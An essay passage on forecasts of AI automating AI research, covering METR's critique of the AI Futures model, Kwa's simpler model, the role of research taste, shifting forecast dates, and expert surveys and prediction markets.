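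Kwa also criticizes the model's complexity. It has 33 parameters, and according to METR it is far too sensitive to one of them, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing that parameter alone can move the forecast date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

The creators answered that a handful of inputs have most of the effect. They also said they use the time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute it will take to automate coding, and would have liked to estimate this in other ways too. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more methods, one based on revenue and one on uplift, which is how much more work people get done with AI than without it. METR has found uplift hard to measure because so few programmers are now willing to work without AI, as Lifland and his interviewer discussed on AXRP.

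The time horizon required to automate coding caused less disagreement. Lifland thought automating all coding might require a time horizon of about 125 years. Kwa called this "complete overkill" for automating enough coding to make experiments and taste the bottleneck, and another of the model's creators agreed. If they are right, taste could start to limit progress well before AI can replace every programmer.

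### Acceleration without taste

Kwa's alternative model has eight parameters and no separate term for taste. Kwa assumes that AI automates a growing share, f, of the tasks in AI research, and that people spend all their time on the rest. This multiplies human labor by 1 / (1 − f), so each person's work counts double at 50 percent automation and a hundredfold at 99 percent. The automated share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.

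In the median run, AI automates more than 99 percent of AI research and development in 2032. In most runs, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. Kwa concludes that AI will probably become extremely powerful on this schedule even if it never develops superhuman research taste.

Most of that growth doesn't come from replacing people. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, research output rises with roughly the 0.2 power of labor, so a hundred times as much labor multiplies output by only about 2.5. Growth in computing power contributes more. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours, with inputs he describes as educated guesses, and he doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

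AI could still need taste even though the equations leave it out. Kwa treats early research taste as part of the planning involved in coding, and ignores the later kind. If choosing experiments is among the tasks that AI automates on the way to 99 percent, the model depends on AI acquiring some taste. If it is in the last 1 percent, people still do all of it, and the model depends on their being able to direct a hundred times as much work.

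Anthropic makes a similar argument in prose. It says that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people who focus on setting direction and leave the rest to Claude will steer far more work than before, and the acceleration will compound.

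The first half of this is plausible. If direction-setting takes 5 percent of a researcher's time and AI does everything else instantly, she can direct 20 projects in the time she used to spend on one, without giving any decision less thought. But she also needs computing power for 20 projects. If her company has only twice as much as before, most projects will be delayed, and she will again have to choose which experiments to run.

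The claim that the acceleration compounds needs more support. If people still do 5 percent of the work, the speedup can't exceed 20 times, however good the AI gets. The acceleration can continue only if the human share keeps shrinking, to 1 percent and then further. For that to happen, either AI has to take over some of the direction-setting, which requires taste, or each human decision has to cover more work.

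The AI Futures Model has the same kind of ceiling. Lifland recalled on AXRP that unlimited coding with today's taste might speed up software research about 15 times. That estimate is very uncertain. According to Kwa's summary, the group's 90 percent range for the speed of research with unlimited coding runs from 2 to 201. Once research reaches the ceiling, better coding adds almost nothing unless the company also gets more computing power or better taste. A feedback loop based on coding alone therefore fades, but one based on taste might continue.

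METR estimates that the acceleration at Anthropic is close to twofold, well below these ceilings. A large speedup could still come later, but the estimate doesn't show that one will.

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) writes that if scaling trends continue, we should prepare for models creative enough to replace human researchers as a source of new research directions. He bases his view of AI progress on the combined trend across many benchmarks, and grants that each has its own flaws. Combining benchmarks smooths out flaws that differ from one to the next, but it can't correct for a shared flaw, such as the fact that hardly any of them test taste.

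### The forecasters' dates

The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones. The first is an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the same and also matches the research taste of the company's best researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers.

In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave 2031 as his median for the superhuman AI researcher. With his settings, AI taste matched that of the median researcher in about May 2030, when AI was making coding about ten times faster. This seemed about right to him intuitively, but there was little other evidence for it.

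The medians come with a lot of uncertainty. Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032, but he gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after 2085.

The December model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's *AI 2027* model had. At the upper end of that range, the group attributed about two years of the difference to a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. It attributed about one year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and new parameter estimates.

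One of the corrections accounts for the fact that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a given speedup has less effect over time. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. The group says that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

The forecasts then moved the other way. About three months after the model came out, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. On November 10, 2026, it published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

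The group's forecast date moved several years later and then earlier again within twelve months. Revising it was reasonable because the evidence changed, and AI did progress quickly in 2026, but a date that moves this much can't support precise plans. The forecast is also mostly about coding, since that is where the data are. The group's estimate of how soon taste will follow still depends on the slope, which nobody has measured.

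Some older forecasts avoided the problem by leaving taste out. They compared the computing power of machines with that of the human brain and assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the two matched. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that this would happen by 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has done surprisingly well, and the later dates look less strange than they once did. But Moravec's first date was wrong, and it is too early to score the others.

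### Surveys and markets

AI researchers as a group have given much later dates. In a 2023 survey cited in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the median year was 2047 for machines to outperform people at every possible task and 2116 for full automation of all human occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should follow fairly soon after machines outperform people at every task, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the questions through. The answers also changed a great deal depending on whether respondents were asked for the probability of an event by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability.

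The same post cites a combined forecast from Metaculus, where people compete to make accurate predictions, and Manifold, a prediction market. In December 2025, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, by 2030. The most optimistic people at Anthropic and OpenAI were naming 2027 and 2028. They know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but their companies benefit when investors believe such dates.

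These forecasts cover taste only as part of general capability. An AI system that outperforms people at every task must have better taste than they do, but AI could reach that level of taste years before it meets the rest of the definition. Someone who expects AGI in 2047 might therefore expect AI to choose better experiments than people do by 2035, and their survey answer wouldn't show it.

AI Impacts, the research group that ran the 2023 survey, has asked researchers more directly about creative work. In its 2016 survey, the median forecast for when AI would write a New York Times bestseller was 2049. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 50 percent chance that by 2028 AI would be able to produce a song listeners couldn't distinguish from a new one by a popular musician.

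Neither the bestseller forecast nor the song forecast is quite about taste. A book can become a bestseller because of publicity or because a machine wrote it, and a convincing imitation of a musician relies on the musician's existing taste. The song forecast is at least easy to check, since a tester could play fans an artist's unreleased song alongside several AI versions and ask which is real. The blind tests of fiction used short passages and stories, so they don't show how close AI is to writing a whole book that many people would buy.
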